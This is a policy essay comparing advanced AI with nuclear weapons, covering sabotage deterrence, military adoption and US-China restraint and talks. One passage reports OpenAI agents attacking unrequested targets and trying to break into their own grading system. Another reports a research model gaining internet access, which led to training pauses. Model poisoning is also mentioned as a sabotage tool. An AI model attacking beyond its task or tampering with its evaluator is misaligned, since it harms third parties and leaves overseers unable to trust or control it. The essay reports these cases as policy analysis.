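The threat is against the rival's AI project, whereas nuclear deterrence threatens its cities. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), which discusses the same idea under the name "Threat of Sabotage", describes how such sabotage could escalate. A state might start with cyberattacks or by poisoning a model (secretly corrupting it so that it behaves badly). In extreme cases, it might destroy data centres or the factories and suppliers that provide the chips.

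A rival also has to recognise when to act, since ordinary progress in AI would not justify an attack. The main warning sign for Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang is what they call a recursion, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, so progress speeds up sharply. Foreign intelligence services would have to detect this by watching data centres, recruiting employees or breaking into company networks.

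Finally, the threat must be credible. The state running the project has to believe that its rival can do serious damage and would accept the risk of retaliation. It also has to believe that its rival will leave it alone if it holds back, since otherwise it gains nothing by restraint. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that self-interest makes the threat credible, because superpowers "will not accept a large disadvantage in AI capabilities" and so would take considerable risks to prevent one.

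If this works, nobody has to carry out the threat, because each government knows what would happen and avoids provocative projects. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang therefore oppose an American "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence like the one the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission had recommended a few months earlier. They think such a project would typically lead to extreme escalation.

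States have sabotaged dangerous programmes before. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* cites the Allied attacks on Germany's nuclear research during the Second World War, the American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran, and American cyber operations against North Korea. These cases show that governments are willing to sabotage a rival's programme, but they are poor evidence for mutual deterrence. Germany was at war with the Allies, while Iran and North Korea were far weaker than the United States. None of the three programmes stopped because its leaders feared sabotage, and North Korea obtained nuclear weapons anyway. When the Soviet Union and then China were building their first bombs, American officials discussed preventive attacks and decided against them.

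#### Objections and replies

One difficulty is detection. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* notes that for an arrangement to be stable, each side must be able to see enough of the other's projects and be capable enough of sabotaging them. Large data centres are easy to see, but the research inside them is not. Anthropic disclosed that it had trained most of its 2026 models with less computing power than outsiders assumed, which shows how inaccurate hardware-based estimates can be. A state that sees too little may attack a harmless project or fail to detect one it would consider a threat.

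Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang reply that governments can reduce the uncertainty. They want states to distinguish in advance between acceptable uses of AI and destabilising projects, and to allow inspections in which AI does some of the checking so that fewer secrets leak. This would help, but a threat that each state can make alone would then require negotiation. Rivals that could agree on inspections might also be able to agree on direct limits.

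*Against racing to AGI* (2025) raises a more serious objection. It warns that as companies improve their surveillance and defences, covert sabotage could become impossible, leaving missile attack as the only threat, which would be dangerously unstable. A government that wanted to stop a rival's training run would then have to choose between doing nothing and bombing the territory of a nuclear power. The paper acknowledges that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang treat physical attacks as a last resort. They also suggest building large data centres in remote areas so that an attack would kill fewer people, much as the superpowers put many of their missile silos far from big cities.

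Remote sites would limit the casualties, but deterrence by sabotage would still require the projects to remain vulnerable. Nuclear deterrence, by contrast, became more stable as each side made its weapons harder to destroy. Governments also want companies to protect their models from thieves and terrorists, and much of the same security keeps out foreign saboteurs.

A rival would also have to attack the data centre before training finishes, because afterwards the company can store copies of the model in several places. But the evidence of danger is weakest at that early stage. Even a successful attack might only cause a delay, and a country with many large data centres would recover sooner than one with few.

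The proposal still has an advantage over an open race, in which a state sabotages its rival to finish first. Under mutual deterrence both sides slow down, as *Against racing to AGI* points out, which leaves more time to make advanced systems safe. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* adds that this situation might arise by default, since states could begin to threaten each other's projects without a treaty. MAIM is therefore more convincing as a warning of what frightened governments might do than as a plan for keeping the peace.

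### How far AI resembles a nuclear weapon

The bomb that the United States dropped on Hiroshima killed between 70,000 and 140,000 people by the end of 1945. No use of AI has had a comparable effect. An AI model can do physical damage only through something else, such as a power grid, a weapon or a germ, and each of these adds steps that can fail or that defenders can block. The potential harm is still large, and not only from hacking. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that several developers added safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that a model would help a novice make a biological weapon. Estimates of the worst that an AI model could do vary enormously, whereas physicists can calculate what a warhead will do.

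Nuclear weapons and advanced AI look most alike in the materials they require. A bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which very few facilities can produce. The IAEA treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or eight kilograms of plutonium, as roughly enough for one bomb. Frontier AI needs advanced chips, which also come from a handful of suppliers, and the OpenAI paper by Pruet and colleagues lists such dependencies among the factors that decide which countries can keep up. But Nvidia sells millions of chips a year to private customers. More importantly, every new bomb requires its own uranium or plutonium, whereas copying a trained model costs almost nothing, and running the copy takes far fewer chips than training the original did.

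AI differs most sharply from nuclear weapons in how easily it can be copied. With help from spies, the Soviet Union took four years to reproduce the American bomb, and after eight decades only nine countries have nuclear weapons. A thief who steals a frontier model's weights has the model itself, and a developer who publishes them gives it to everyone. Anthropic expected others to match Mythos within months even without stealing it. Controls meant to keep the number of owners small for decades are unlikely to work for a technology that spreads this quickly.

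Outsiders can see much of a nuclear programme because enrichment plants and reactors are large and instruments around the world can detect a test explosion. AI data centres are also large, but a satellite photograph does not show whether the computers inside are training a dangerous model or answering customers' questions. A model that gains a new ability produces no signal comparable to the seismic waves from a nuclear test, so other governments may learn of it only when its developer tells them.

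A nuclear warhead has no ordinary civilian use. Nuclear reactors do, but most run on uranium enriched to only a few per cent, far below the level that weapons designers prefer, so inspectors can measure enrichment to help distinguish civilian from military use. With AI, the same abilities often serve both beneficial and harmful uses. Krishnan notes that the abilities that let Mythos find flaws for defenders also let it find them for attackers. The Federation of American Scientists, or FAS (2026), reported that participants at a meeting on AI and nuclear weapons emphasised that states had developed and tightly controlled nuclear technology, while private companies and commercial demand drive most AI research.

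#### Defence and stability

Countries can defend against AI-assisted hacking, though slowly, whereas none has a reliable defence against a large nuclear attack. Engineers can repair the flaws that a model finds, and Anthropic argues that in the long run AI should help defenders at least as much as attackers. In April 2026 it gave more than fifty companies access to Mythos for defensive work, along with $100 million in credits. At that time, according to Krishnan, developers had fixed fewer than 1% of the flaws that Mythos had found. Many water utilities and regional hospitals lack the staff to act on such findings. Engineers also cannot easily update the software in an implanted pacemaker or shut down a nuclear reactor for every fix.

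Earlier scholars of cyber conflict thought that people exaggerated the attacker's advantage. According to Krishnan's summary, they argued that successful attacks mostly reflected poor management by the victim and rarely produced decisive political results, and that the difficulty of tracing an attack constrained attackers as well as defenders. Krishnan believes that Mythos has overturned all three points. The model does make attacks cheaper and faster, which weakens the first point. But cheaper and faster attacks do not necessarily achieve more politically, and Krishnan gives no case in which one did. Krishnan also recommends backup systems and manual controls, which are useful only if defenders can limit the damage, whereas no comparable measures protect a city from a nuclear warhead.

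The last property is whether rivalry can settle into a stable balance. Krause (2025) distinguishes crisis stability, in which no state has an incentive to use nuclear weapons first during a crisis, from arms race stability, in which no state has an incentive to build more weapons to offset another's advantage. Scholars dispute both definitions. Second-strike capability helped provide crisis stability in the Cold War, because a state that launched a surprise attack would still face retaliation. AI has no clear equivalent. A state that knows of a secret software flaw has a reason to exploit it early, because the flaw loses its value once someone repairs it. In an arms race, each new model may also offer abilities that the last one lacked. The sudden jumps in power that Pruet and colleagues describe could even reverse which state deters the other.

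In *Why the nuclear analogy is wrong for artificial intelligence*, Moratto (2026) rejects the comparison largely on these grounds and argues that a balance of power will not bring AI competition to a plateau. The contrast is real but easy to overstate, because the nuclear balance looks more orderly now than it did to the people who built it. The world's stock of nuclear warheads kept growing until 1986, four decades after Hiroshima, and the superpowers came close to war over Cuba in 1962.

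The speed of AI development may matter more. In *Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan on AI and National Security* (2024), Sullivan, then President Biden's national security adviser, put the pace of AI first among the features that set it apart from earlier technologies, including nuclear weapons. Governments took about twenty years after the first bomb to agree on the first important treaties restricting nuclear weapons. A frontier AI model would be many generations out of date after that long.

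### Why a code-breaking quantum computer is even less like a bomb

A CRQC's main use would be espionage. It would do no direct physical damage, but its owner could forge the digital signatures that prove where a software update came from, which could help an attacker disable equipment.

The owner of a cryptographically relevant quantum computer (CRQC) would have reason to keep it secret, because rivals would replace their encryption if they knew about it. Britain hid its ability to read German messages during the Second World War for the same reason, and it kept its methods secret until the 1970s. The owner of a CRQC could therefore hardly use it to threaten anyone, whereas nuclear deterrence requires an enemy to know that the weapon exists.

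Potential victims can also reduce the harm from quantum codebreaking in advance by switching to post-quantum cryptography, whereas no software change could protect a city from a hydrogen bomb. The switch does not protect messages that a rival has already collected.

A cryptographically relevant quantum computer (CRQC) resembles a nuclear weapon more than AI does only in its scarcity. It would be very hard to build, and nobody could copy it by downloading a file. Wartime code-breaking is a much better comparison than the bomb. A CRQC would also have civilian uses, so a government could not treat every large quantum computer as a weapon.

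### Which of the claims survives

The claim about mass harm is partly right. AI could contribute to a catastrophe through hacking, the misuse of biology or an accident in a nuclear crisis, and governments have good reason to prepare for this. But AI has not yet caused destruction on a nuclear scale, and the word "weapon" suggests a far more direct and predictable effect than current models have.

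The claim about coercion is the weakest, at least between great powers. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, and Sam Winter-Levy argued in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez recorded in November 2025 that superior AI gives a country only limited power over a rival that can respond to an attack with nuclear weapons. A state with better models may have a richer economy and stronger conventional forces, but it still cannot safely demand the surrender of a nuclear-armed opponent. The claim would be much stronger if AI made it possible to find and destroy that opponent's nuclear forces, because the opponent could then no longer retaliate. Countries with neither nuclear weapons nor a nuclear-armed ally have less protection against coercion.

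The claim about governance is only partly right. *Dos activos estratégicos que requieren control*, from the Argentine defence university UNDEF, treats AI and nuclear weapons as strategic assets that both need control, and links Ratcliffe's remark to American export restrictions on the strongest models. Governments can count advanced chips and locate large data centres, so some methods from nuclear policy could apply to AI. But they cannot recall a model whose weights are public, or reserve for a few states a product that companies sell worldwide. Krishnan takes the regulators of aviation and nuclear power plants as models for emergency authority. These regulators try to make a widely used technology safe, which suits AI better than a system designed to stop most countries from having it.

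Ratcliffe's comparison conveys how important he thinks AI is, but he recommended adopting it faster and did not ask for nuclear-style control. In the same speech, he promised to complete most of the CIA's technology purchases within six months, down from three years or more, and said the agency could not wait for a risk-free approach.

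## The view that adoption matters more than invention

A new technology adds to a country's military power only after its armed forces have bought it, trained people to use it and reorganised around it. Strategists who start from this premise think Washington and Beijing pay too much attention to who has the best AI model. Much of their evidence comes from past cases in which the country that invented a weapon gained less from it than its rivals did.

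### Horowitz on money and organisation

The British navy invented the aircraft carrier in 1918. It led the world in using battleships, and it expected carriers to launch planes that would spot targets for the battleships' guns. The American and Japanese navies instead used the carrier as a floating airfield, which transformed naval warfare. The political scientist Michael Horowitz uses this case in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018) to warn that the United States could lead in inventing AI and still fall behind in using it.

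The warning rests on adoption capacity theory, which Horowitz (2010) sets out in *The Diffusion of Military Power*. Under this theory, a state that wants to adopt a new way of fighting needs the money to buy or build the technology and an organisation that can change its recruiting, training or operations. The cost depends partly on whether the technology is commercial or purely military. Reorganisation is hardest when the innovation disrupts what a force regards as its main task, or threatens the standing of powerful people inside it, such as fighter pilots in an air force.

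Carrier warfare required a great deal of money and reorganisation. According to Albert Chavez's review of *The Diffusion of Military Power*, most navies did not attempt it after the Second World War, and many preferred submarines and missiles that could sink carriers. Nuclear weapons are very expensive but require little reorganisation, so they widened the gap between the major powers and everyone else.

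In 2018, Horowitz described two paths AI could follow. If armed forces use much the same AI as companies do, it will spread quickly and give first movers little advantage. If the most valuable military uses depend on secret research, or on more computing power than most countries can afford, the richest states will pull further ahead. Open-weight models have since made the first path more likely for many uses, because any army can download them. But an army may still have to change how it works to use them well. Horowitz notes that leading militaries often struggle to make such changes, since it is hard to argue for disruption in a force that believes it is already winning.

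### Ding on electricity

Jeffrey Ding, another political scientist, studies general-purpose technologies such as the steam engine, electricity and the computer. These technologies keep improving and have uses throughout the economy, but their full benefits come only when other things change too. A factory that replaced its steam engine with one electric motor saved little energy. The large gains came after factories gave each machine its own motor and changed their layout. Industry first used dynamos in the 1870s, but electricity did not have its full effect on manufacturing productivity until the 1920s.

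Ding and Dafoe argue in *Engines of Power* (2021) that such technologies change armed forces in the same slow way. The effects come from many small improvements, and some arrive indirectly, through factories that can produce more weapons. Forces that can draw on a strong civilian industry for engineers and equipment benefit most.

The main case compares Britain with Russia. The Russian military jammed Japanese radio in 1904, the first use of electronic warfare in combat. It also trained scientists, sponsored research and bought more electricity than any other Russian customer. But Russia had no leading electrical company and too few skilled workers, and the First World War cut off the imported parts it relied on. At the Battle of Tannenberg in 1914, one of the two main Russian armies had 25 telephones and a handful of Morse machines. The Russians could not encrypt their messages properly,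 so the Germans learned their marching orders and captured 100,000 men. Britain, which had a much stronger electrical industry, broke German ciphers and tracked German communications at sea.

Ding and Dafoe test two other possible explanations for Russia's failure, that it was poorer and that its officers disliked new technology, by looking at submarines, which have few other uses. Russia had 18 diesel-electric submarines before the war, and the best were as good as foreign ones, so it could adopt a narrow technology much better than a broad one. The comparison supports the theory but does not prove it, because it covers only two countries and the technologies overlap. Russia's submarines relied on German diesel-electric engines, so they too suffered from the country's weak electrical industry.

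Ding and Dafoe date the current wave of AI from the early 2010s and suggest that, if it follows the same timetable as electricity, its main military effects might not arrive until around the 2050s. They also expect that a large pool of engineers who can adapt models to particular jobs will matter more than a few star researchers. They disagree with Horowitz's suggestion that commercial AI could narrow the gap between armed forces. In their view, acquiring one dynamo does not electrify an army, and by the same reasoning it would take more than downloading a model to adopt AI.

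### A lead of months and a delay of years

The Cipher Brief reported in 2026 that open Chinese models were three to six months behind the best American ones by some estimates, and closer to seven months behind by Epoch AI's. Armed forces take years to turn such models into an advantage in battle. Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, said in October 2025 that the American military was "charitably" five years behind the frontier in adopting AI, and perhaps ten. If so, a lead of six to twelve months between American and Chinese laboratories has no military value. Scharre calls the contest an "adoption competition" between two countries with roughly the same technology.

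Scharre's figure is a judgement, and it depends on what counts as adoption. American forces can get recent models without waiting five years. Anthropic had frontier models on classified American networks in 2025. In December of that year, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth launched GenAI.mil, a platform that first offered Google's Gemini, and ordered all personnel to use the platform in their work.

Using AI models in battle takes longer. Aaron Estes, a former defence and intelligence official, told The Cipher Brief that the Pentagon's biggest obstacle is the gap between a prototype and "trusted operational use". Commanders need clean data and clear rules about who may act on a model's output, and engineers have to connect the model to systems that were not designed for it. Most military AI also requires an internet connection, which an enemy would try to cut. OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon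 provides its models only through the cloud, so the military cannot build them into weapons or field equipment. In March 2026 the Army announced a project to develop AI that works when communications fail, but the project is at an early stage.

The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* makes a similar complaint about new technology in general, criticising the "lagging pace" at which the Pentagon buys it. It also says that American forces have been slow to apply lessons from recent wars to training and doctrine.

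Widespread use of AI does not by itself make a country powerful. Stanford University's AI Index, which The Cipher Brief cites, ranks the United States 24th in the world for AI adoption, at 28%, behind Singapore at 61% and the United Arab Emirates at 54%, neither of which is a great power. The argument for adoption applies best to rivals of similar size and wealth, such as the United States and China.

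### AI's share of the defence budget

Scharre also told Rodriguez that AI accounts for about 1% of the American defence budget, which is hard to reconcile with leaders' claims that it is their top priority. He credited the figure to Bloomberg but gave no year. It probably comes from a Bloomberg Government estimate of $5 billion for AI research and development in the 2020 budget, or about 0.7% of more than $700 billion. Scharre's *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) cites that estimate.

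The figure is now out of date. The Pentagon requested $53.6 billion for "autonomy, drone platforms and contested logistics" in fiscal 2027, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD moves to make its largest-ever investment in drones and anti-drone weapons* (2026). That is about 3.6% of a $1.5 trillion request. A year earlier, it requested $13.4 billion for autonomous systems. The two percentages measure different things, because the newer one includes aircraft and supplies that involve little AI and excludes AI spending elsewhere in the budget.

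Almost all the increase was for one office, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group. Its budget would grow from $225.9 million to $54.6 billion, apparently the largest one-year rise for any defence programme or office (Bloomberg Government, *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask*, 2026). Most of the money depended on reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass budget measures by a simple majority (Breaking Defense, *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG*, 2026). By June, senior senators doubted that another reconciliation bill would pass (Novelly, *‘A terrible risk’*, 2026).

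Scharre argued that the F-35 was the Pentagon's real priority. The Senate's 2027 spending bill gives the aircraft $14 billion, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' *Defense, 2027*. That is about a quarter of what the Pentagon requested for autonomy and drones, so Scharre's argument would no longer hold if Congress granted the request in full. Even then, buying drones would not show that units had learned to fight with them.

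### Grossman and Goldman on "analytic superiority"

In *From Data to Victory*, Grossman and Goldman (2026) argue that armed forces are running the "wrong race" by hurrying to deploy the latest AI. Robert Grossman directs a data science centre at the University of Chicago, and Emily Goldman is a strategist at the National Security Agency. They want commanders to seek "analytic superiority", an advantage in collecting data, building models from it and using those models, while preventing the enemy from doing the same.

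Proponents of this view argue that a model soldiers are already using is worth more to them than a better one still in development. They compare adopting AI to climbing a ladder. A team must complete a software project, then a data project and finally a machine-learning project, and it can fail at any step. In a company such as Google, one strategy can guide all of this work. In armed forces, separate units usually run the computers, build the models and carry out operations, so a good model may never leave the laboratory.

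Proponents of this view mainly cite Ukraine's drone war, in which each side has gained an advantage without needing a frontier model. Russian jamming cut the radio link between a drone and its pilot. Ukrainian engineers responded with software that locks onto a patch of pixels, such as the image of a tank. The pilot selects the target before the drone comes within range of the jammers, and the software steers it the rest of the way. More expensive weapons had used the technique since the 1970s. In 2025 Russia regained the advantage by controlling its own drones through fibre-optic cables, which nobody can jam.

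Grossman and Goldman criticise the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 for seeking dominance through the most powerful models. The strategy covers computing, data access and deployment, but they find no method in it for deciding which uses of AI matter most, and too little on moving experiments into service. They ask readers to imagine one side using frontier models to advise commanders and manage supplies while the other puts small models on soldiers' phones and links the phones directly to one another, but they do not say which side would win.

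The argument that adoption matters more than invention is most convincing for narrow tasks. Tracking a tank requires a certain accuracy, and once a model reaches it, a better model adds little. In planning or hacking, however, how good a model needs to be depends on the opponent's ability. If AI gives one side the extra foresight that Pruet and colleagues describe, better organisation may not make up for a weaker model. Grossman and Goldman reply to part of this by pointing out that small specialised models found some of the software flaws that Mythos had found, but finding some of them takes less ability than finding them all.

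### What Chinese experts say about their own forces

China's armed forces have adoption problems too. Bresnick (2024), in *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, examined 130 Chinese journal articles on military AI from 2020 to 2022 and focused on 59 that discussed obstacles. Most of the writers, who included military officers, defence engineers and academics, believed that the United States was ahead in the military use of AI.

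Many of their worries were about data. Experts from the Dalian Naval Academy wrote that the military still recorded some data on paper and seldom digitised it. The services had trouble sharing their data with each other. China has not fought a war in more than four decades, so it has little combat data with which to train AI, and its exercises lack the scale and intensity of real fighting. Others complained that Chinese sensors were much worse than the best foreign ones, and that ageing communications equipment could not carry enough video from drones.

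They also distrusted the technology. Several warned that commanders could not tell why a model had recommended an action, or that an enemy could corrupt its training data. They proposed remedies such as methods that learn from small samples, partnerships with commercial data firms, and large numbers of cheaper sensors to make up for poor quality.

These accounts conflict with a common American view, repeated by The Cipher Brief, that China can put its technology companies to work for its military "tomorrow" while the United States first has to pass a bill. Ordering companies to cooperate does not give a military combat experience. However, nearly all of the articles predate the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. The writers may not have known about secret programmes, and censorship may have removed the harshest criticism. Engineers seeking research money also have a reason to emphasise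 shortcomings.

### Quantum technology

Armed forces have no useful quantum computer to adopt yet. In *Quantum Technologies, Part Two* (2026), James Giordano concludes that quantum computing is not ready for "immediate military utility". He directs a centre on disruptive technology at the National Defense University, which trains senior American officers, but the assessment is his personal view.

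Giordano divides the risks by time. Over the next five years, a rival might surprise the United States with quantum sensors in a few specialised roles. In the following decade, the main danger is that the country will replace its encryption too slowly. The National Security Agency expects national security systems to complete the change by 2035. Giordano places large, reliable quantum computers that affect code-breaking and weapons design 16 to 30 years away, when forecasts are least dependable. Giordano recommends testing sensors under realistic conditions, such as jammed satellite navigation, and judging progress by military usefulness instead of qubit counts.

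Adoption matters for defence even before any country has a quantum computer that can break current encryption. Every ministry, ship and satellite that uses vulnerable encryption needs new software or equipment.

The argument for adoption is much weaker for the code-breaking machine itself. One intelligence agency could run a CRQC with a small team of specialists, and it already employs the analysts needed to read the decrypted messages. In Horowitz's terms, the machine would be closer to a nuclear weapon than to an aircraft carrier, so invention could matter more than adoption.

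### Whether AI will spread faster than electricity did

Ding and Dafoe's comparison with electricity may overstate how long AI adoption will take. Electrification required power stations, wiring and new factories, but an armed force can give a new model to every office with a computer as soon as its network and security rules allow. Ding and Dafoe also cite evidence that newer general-purpose technologies have raised productivity sooner than older ones did. American forces have already used AI in the Iran war, decades before the 2050s, although this early use does not rule out a much larger effect later.

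Unlike the dynamo, AI could also help with its own adoption. Models can write the software that connects them to old databases, turn paper records into usable data and teach staff to use new tools. These jobs make up much of the first two steps on Grossman and Goldman's ladder. If AI shortened the delay from five years to one, a six-month lead in models would start to matter.

Some causes of delay have little to do with software. The US Navy could have used radio from 1899 but took about 15 years to integrate it fully, partly because senior officers saw it as a threat to their authority at sea. AI cannot give a commander legal permission to rely on its advice, and it cannot supply data from a war that has not happened. Drone technology now changes in weeks, according to Space Force Lieutenant General Steven Whitney in an interview with DefenseScoop, but factories still have to produce the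 drones and sensors.

The speed of adoption will therefore probably vary by military task. Scharre expects it to be fastest in cyber operations, where AI works directly on computers and needs no new vehicles or supply lines. A small lead in models could be valuable there for as long as it lasted. But when one force can deploy software quickly, its rivals can often copy it quickly too, so faster adoption could make a lead more useful but also shorter.

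## The view that great powers should restrain themselves

Supporters of restraint think the United States and China would be safer if both accepted limits on advanced AI. They do not expect the two governments to become friends. In *No Losers*, Perkovich quotes a classic definition of arms control as "all the forms of military cooperation between potential enemies" that make war less likely, less destructive or less expensive to prepare for.

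A country or company can restrain itself on its own. Rivals can also agree not to use AI for certain purposes, such as launching nuclear weapons, or to limit the development of AI itself, which is much harder to check. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) explains that older treaties vary in a similar way. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty tries to stop the underlying technology from spreading. The treaties on landmines and cluster munitions ban the weapons but not the underlying technology, and the New START treaty allowed nuclear weapons but limited their number.

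### Why rivals might accept limits

The argument rests on three premises:

1. Some of the harms that AI could cause would fall on both rivals.
2. Haste makes those harms more likely.
3. Limits leave each side better off if the other side keeps them.

Accidents are the clearest case of shared harm. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, describes an incident in which a large group of OpenAI's AI agents carried out cyberattacks on targets that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to break into the system that graded their performance. The damage was small, but Amodei fears that within six to 12 months a more capable group could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers. Such a network would cross national borders. Many military uses of AI, however, harm only one side. If AI makes one country's missiles more accurate, only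 its enemies suffer, so the premise of shared harm covers only part of what worries strategists.

The premise about haste is plausible because a developer that fears being overtaken has less time for testing. But slowing down helps only if developers use the extra time well. Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about how a dangerous one might behave. He argues that researchers can learn this from current models, and that an extra year or two of such research could greatly reduce the risk.

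Whether limits leave both sides better off depends on how long a lead in AI lasts. The leading country gives up little by slowing down if rivals catch up within months, but a great deal if a small lead can become permanent dominance. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, accepts that a leader who expected lasting dominance would have no incentive to let others monitor its progress. The case for restraint is therefore strongest if an early lead is not decisive.

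### Holding back alone

In 1969 President Nixon renounced biological weapons without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same. American officials had concluded that the weapons were of little use to a country that already had nuclear ones. Unilateral restraint is easiest when a state gives up something it does not much need.

AI companies, by contrast, have held back because their own systems alarmed them. According to Axios, OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results) for two weeks in August 2026. It then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes the changes that followed. The company now trains its frontier models without live internet access, and a central system can stop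 a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

These pauses show that a leading company can stop and restart training when it wants to. They are weak evidence that it would accept a long delay while its rivals carried on, because each lasted about two weeks and OpenAI could end the pause at any time.

### Limits on particular uses

In November 2024 President Biden and President Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their joint political statement included no inspections or penalties. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that no government is likely to hand nuclear launch decisions to a machine anyway. If so, the promise was easy to make and both sides will probably keep it, but it does little to reduce the danger, because a president who keeps control of the decision can still act on a false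 warning from an AI system.

President Trump and Xi went further in Shenzhen in November 2026, according to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent first says that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. The second statement is much narrower, because it leaves out the thousands of small decisions that armies make in every battle. "Involved" is also weaker than "control". A Ukrainian pilot who selects a tank and lets software steer the drone the rest of the way is involved, and so, arguably, is an officer who approves a list of a hundred targets without reading it.

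Outsiders could not easily check whether an army was keeping a promise to require human approval for attacks. The same drone can wait for approval or attack without it, depending on its software, and an army can change the software overnight.

For more than a decade, the United Nations has discussed autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action. In November 2026, 128 states met to review the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and incendiaries. Secretary-General António Guterres urged them to negotiate a binding agreement with "clear prohibitions and restrictions", according to Global Issues' *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (2026). Nearly 100 countries supported talks on a binding ban.

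After negotiating through the last night, the states agreed only to spend two years drafting an international instrument on autonomous weapons, as The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026) reported. Opposition from large arms producers, including the United States and Russia, weakened the text, and the states left open whether the instrument would be binding (CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026)). The convention works by consensus, so a few states can block what most others want. The General Assembly decides by majority, and 163 states backed its resolution on the issue, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. But its resolutions are not binding, and a treaty without the main military powers would leave out most of the weapons that matter.

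Such limits have a mixed record. The Washington think tank CNAS (2022) judged that a ban on all military AI was probably infeasible because the technology is widely available, but that states could prohibit specific uses. The ban on lasers designed to blind people permanently has worked very well. Attempts to restrain submarine warfare and the bombing of cities failed. Navies and air forces thought they needed submarines and bombers to win, whereas few armies saw blinding lasers as essential. By this standard, a ban on AI control of nuclear launch has good prospects, but a ban on autonomous drones has poor ones as long as radio jamming makes autonomy useful.

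### Amodei's proposal to slow development

Amodei's September 2026 essay is the best-known recent argument for slowing AI development itself. He had come to believe that AI was advancing drastically faster because models were helping to build their successors. He proposed to "pace the frontier", which meant continuing to train models but giving companies enough time to make each new one safe and letting outsiders confirm that they had done so.

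The plan has three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, so that the evaluators could watch models being trained as well as test the finished ones. Anthropic committed to this immediately. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would need government support, since competition law generally stops rivals from agreeing to hold back their products. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, "to the extent this is possible".

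Dave Karpf, a critic of the technology industry, reports in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that the heads of two competing companies, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX, responded favourably. Karpf was more suspicious. Karpf agrees that competition encourages companies to take risks but objects to letting the industry police itself, especially if led by the company currently ahead. In a newsletter post, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf adds that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's public share sale. Amodei compares the outside evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf replies that bank supervisors are effective because the government can punish a bank that ignores them.

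Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, questions what the plan assumes about China. Bauschard agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but finds the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated", because Amodei does not explain how a slightly better model would lead to military domination. The Toda Peace Institute's *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* had argued in June that risks on this scale require a wider process. It calls for the UN General Assembly to work on ways of verifying frontier AI and to give a prominent role to the countries most exposed to biological and cyber risks.

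In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) answered part of Karpf's criticism by calling for legislation. The law would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and set speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over the work of improving itself. By then Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) complains that Amodei asserts, but does not argue, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

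Amodei's position on a complete pause is less clear. In the November essay he calls one "both infeasible and undesirable". Yet *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026) reports that in early December he said he would support a pause if it was a verifiable global freeze that included China. A verified freeze would remove his fear that authoritarian states would build advanced AI first, but it would not address his other reasons for opposing a pause, which are that AI brings great benefits and that developers can build it safely.

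Some advocates want much more than pacing. They propose that a coalition led by the United States and China halt work towards superintelligence, cap the size of training runs and restrict dangerous research, while letting people keep using existing AI.

### US-Chinese talks in 2026

The United States and China held official talks on AI under President Biden, and at a summit in Beijing in May 2026 they agreed to start a new round. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) cites former American officials who said the talks would give Washington valuable insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. The prospect of such insight gives even a hawkish government a reason to take part, though it may also make the other side less frank.

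Before the first exchanges, the Center for American Progress urged the United States and China to discuss how people might lose control of advanced models and how to moderate the speed of development, though it did not expect a treaty. The exchanges took place in September alongside trade talks, and China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described them as candid and constructive.

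During Xi's visit to Washington later that month, the governments established a regular dialogue on AI and agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares the channel to a nuclear hotline. The official statements are nearly identical, except that the American one uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence". The governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

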